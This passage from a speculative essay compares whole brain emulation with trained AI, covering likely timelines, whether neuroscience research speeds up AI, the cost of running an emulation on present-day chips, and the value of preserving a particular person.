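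### Trained AI first, then emulation

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that emulation depends less on theoretical insight than AI does and more on technology, such as better scanners, that clearly did not exist yet. He was therefore fairly confident that emulation would not succeed within about 15 years. He thought AI might need only the right idea, so it could take longer than emulation or arrive with little warning. On balance, he considered AI more likely to reach superintelligence first.

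He has been right about emulation so far, and expert opinion about AI has been as unstable as his argument suggests. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later.

Even people who expect slower AI progress now tend to give dates for AI that are earlier than the optimistic ones for emulation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Schons's hopeful date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, and Sandberg's simulation gave only a 2.4% chance of one before 2040. For emulation to come first, AI would probably have to arrive later than Erdil expects and emulation earlier than Sandberg expected.

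If AI does come first, it will also change when emulation arrives. Very capable AI could take over tracing neurons and design better experiments, but some steps would still take time. Human neurons grown from stem cells need roughly one to three months to mature before anyone can test how their synapses change. Chemically preparing a whole brain takes weeks. Researchers would then want to scan and emulate at least one mouse to check that they were recording the right things before they destroyed a human brain.

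If the neuron experiments took three months, the mouse two, and the human scan and assembly three, emulation would follow eight months after the AI that made it possible, assuming nothing went wrong. But even a year-long scan might need about 16,000 microscopes faster than any now capable of the job, and a three-month scan would need about 64,000. A delay of a year or more therefore seems more likely. Testing for learning errors that build up slowly could add further time.

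These durations are guesses, and a superintelligent system might find a method nobody has thought of, but they are much shorter than the decades in forecasts that assume human researchers. So someone who agrees with Kokotajlo about 2027 has little reason to keep Sandberg's median of 2064 for emulation. The later date would make sense only if nobody used the AI to develop emulation, perhaps because trained AI had removed the commercial reason to build emulations.

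### Whether brain research speeds up AI

Work on emulation might make AI arrive sooner. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* argues that modelling the brain's components is likely to show engineers how to build "brain-like" AI, which works on the same principles as the brain, before anyone can copy a brain exactly. It gives the example of an inventor in 1900 with a mostly working mechanical bird, who could have used what they learned from it to build a much simpler fixed-wing aeroplane.

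If this is right, AI would arrive before emulation even if nobody had thought of training language models. But the argument conflicts with the usual reason for thinking emulation is feasible, which is that its builders can copy the brain's parts without understanding the whole. AI designers can learn less from emulation if it requires less understanding. They would probably learn little from a bare wiring diagram, but might learn a lot from an accurate account of how synapses change during learning.

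The effect of a modest research programme is probably small. Artificial neural networks began as a loose imitation of neurons, and the convolutional networks used for recognising images borrowed from studies of the visual system. Backpropagation, which trains nearly all of today's networks, and the transformer design behind language models owe little to neuroscience. Suppose neuroscience now accounts for 3% of AI progress, and a $100 million emulation programme amounts to 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience:

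0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

On those assumptions, the programme would make AI arrive less than a day sooner for each year it would otherwise take. If both shares were raised to 10%, the gain would still be under four days per year.

An average like this can miss a rare breakthrough. If neuroscience had a 20% chance each decade of a discovery that saved AI development five years, it would save an average of one year per decade, and the programme's 7% share would be about two and a half days per year. This assumes that emulation research is no more likely than other neuroscience to make the discovery with the same funding. A project to work out the brain's learning rules could have a much larger share of the chance than of the money, because those rules are the most promising place to look.

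Some argue from this that emulation research does net harm. They agree that a finished emulation could be valuable, since it would have human values if it copied a person well. But a project that gets a fifth or even four-fifths of the way produces partial emulations, such as a good model of how one brain region learns. AI developers could use these immediately, while the safety benefit would come only once the emulation was finished. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the model adds to the problem, because it is easier to train the missing piece to be useful than to make it work as it would in a person.

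The disagreement is mostly about whether AI developers still need to learn something undiscovered about the brain. They have recently made very fast progress while borrowing little from neuroscience, which favours the small estimate. The case for harm would be stronger if that progress stalled.

### What an emulation costs to run

If someone had Adler's emulation ready today, it would need somewhere between 10,000 and 40,000 H100 chips, mainly to hold its synapses in memory. Taking 20,000 chips at a rental price of $2 per hour each:

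20,000 × $2 = $40,000 per hour

The range of chip counts gives $20,000 to $80,000. The middle figure assumes event-driven updating, 16-bit numbers for most of the data, and the removal of many weak synapses. Nobody has tested this combination on a brain-sized model.

A senior professional might cost $200 an hour to employ, so the emulation, at $40,000 an hour, would be 200 times as expensive. If the same chips could run it at five times normal speed, which would be difficult, each hour of its work would cost $8,000, still 40 times the professional's rate. Rest would add to the cost. At normal speed, an emulated accountant who worked eight hours in every 24 but ran the whole time would cost $120,000 per working hour. Hanson suggests using "spurs", copies that start the day fresh, do their work and then end, which he estimates would cut costs by a factor of two or three.

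The cost gap between emulation and trained AI is far wider. A 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens, which a language model can write for 3 to 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million tokens. An emulation that took three hours would cost $120,000, or between one and four million times as much. The model might generate a hundred times as many tokens while reasoning and drafting, which would raise its cost to $3 to $9, but the emulation would still cost at least 13,000 times as much. The same 20,000 chips could hold about 1,500 copies of Kimi K2.5, each serving several users at once.

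These figures exclude the cost of making the emulation. If the research and the scan cost $10 billion and one emulation ran continuously for ten years, that would add about $114,000 to the cost of each hour. If a hundred copies ran for those ten years, it would add about $1,100 to each hour that each copy ran.

The more important assumption is that the emulation runs on present-day chips. Computing power per dollar has been growing by about 49% a year. If the whole cost of the emulation fell in step, an hour would cost about $8,000 in 2030 and $6 in 2048, when Schons hopes the first human emulation might exist. But the number of chips needed depends on fast memory, which may not get cheaper as quickly as arithmetic. If the cost fell at half the pace, an hour in 2048 would cost about $500. An emulation built soon after human-level AI, say around 2030, would almost certainly cost more than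 a human worker, but one built in mid-century could cost less.

Cheaper chips would not close the gap with trained AI, because it runs on the same hardware. Developers might train a smaller network to imitate the emulation, and Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s suggests that this could save a lot of computation. But the smaller network would not reproduce the brain's workings, and nobody knows whether it would still match the person after months of new experience. For ordinary work, it would also have to compete with AI trained for the job from the start.

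### What only a particular person can offer

The economic comparison leaves out the main reason to build an emulation of Adler. Her clients want accurate tax returns, and a cheaper program can supply them. But even a better accountant would not satisfy her husband, who might want to go on talking to her, or Adler herself, who might want to go on living, if she would survive being emulated.

The same applies to some kinds of judgement. People might want a decision from a particular judge or scientist because they trust that person's values, and a system that gave good answers might not satisfy them. One proposal is to copy a few trusted people and have the copies oversee powerful AI during a dangerous period. At today's prices, running 100 copies continuously would cost $35 billion a year. The copies would also be too late if emulation came a year or more after the AI they were meant to oversee,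 unless governments had agreed to hold AI back in the meantime.

Trusting the person would not automatically justify trusting the copy, because slightly wrong update rules could change its judgement. Even a perfect copy would be in a situation no human has ever faced, and a record of honesty in ordinary life is limited evidence of how the person would behave there.

Someone who wants to preserve a particular life has less reason to worry that emulation will be late or expensive. Running Adler continuously on 20,000 H100s would cost about $350 million a year. Running her more slowly would save little if her synapses still had to stay in the chips' fast memory. But her family could pause the program, move its roughly three petabytes to ordinary storage, and restart her when computers were cheaper. At $20 per terabyte per month, storage would cost about $60,000 a month.
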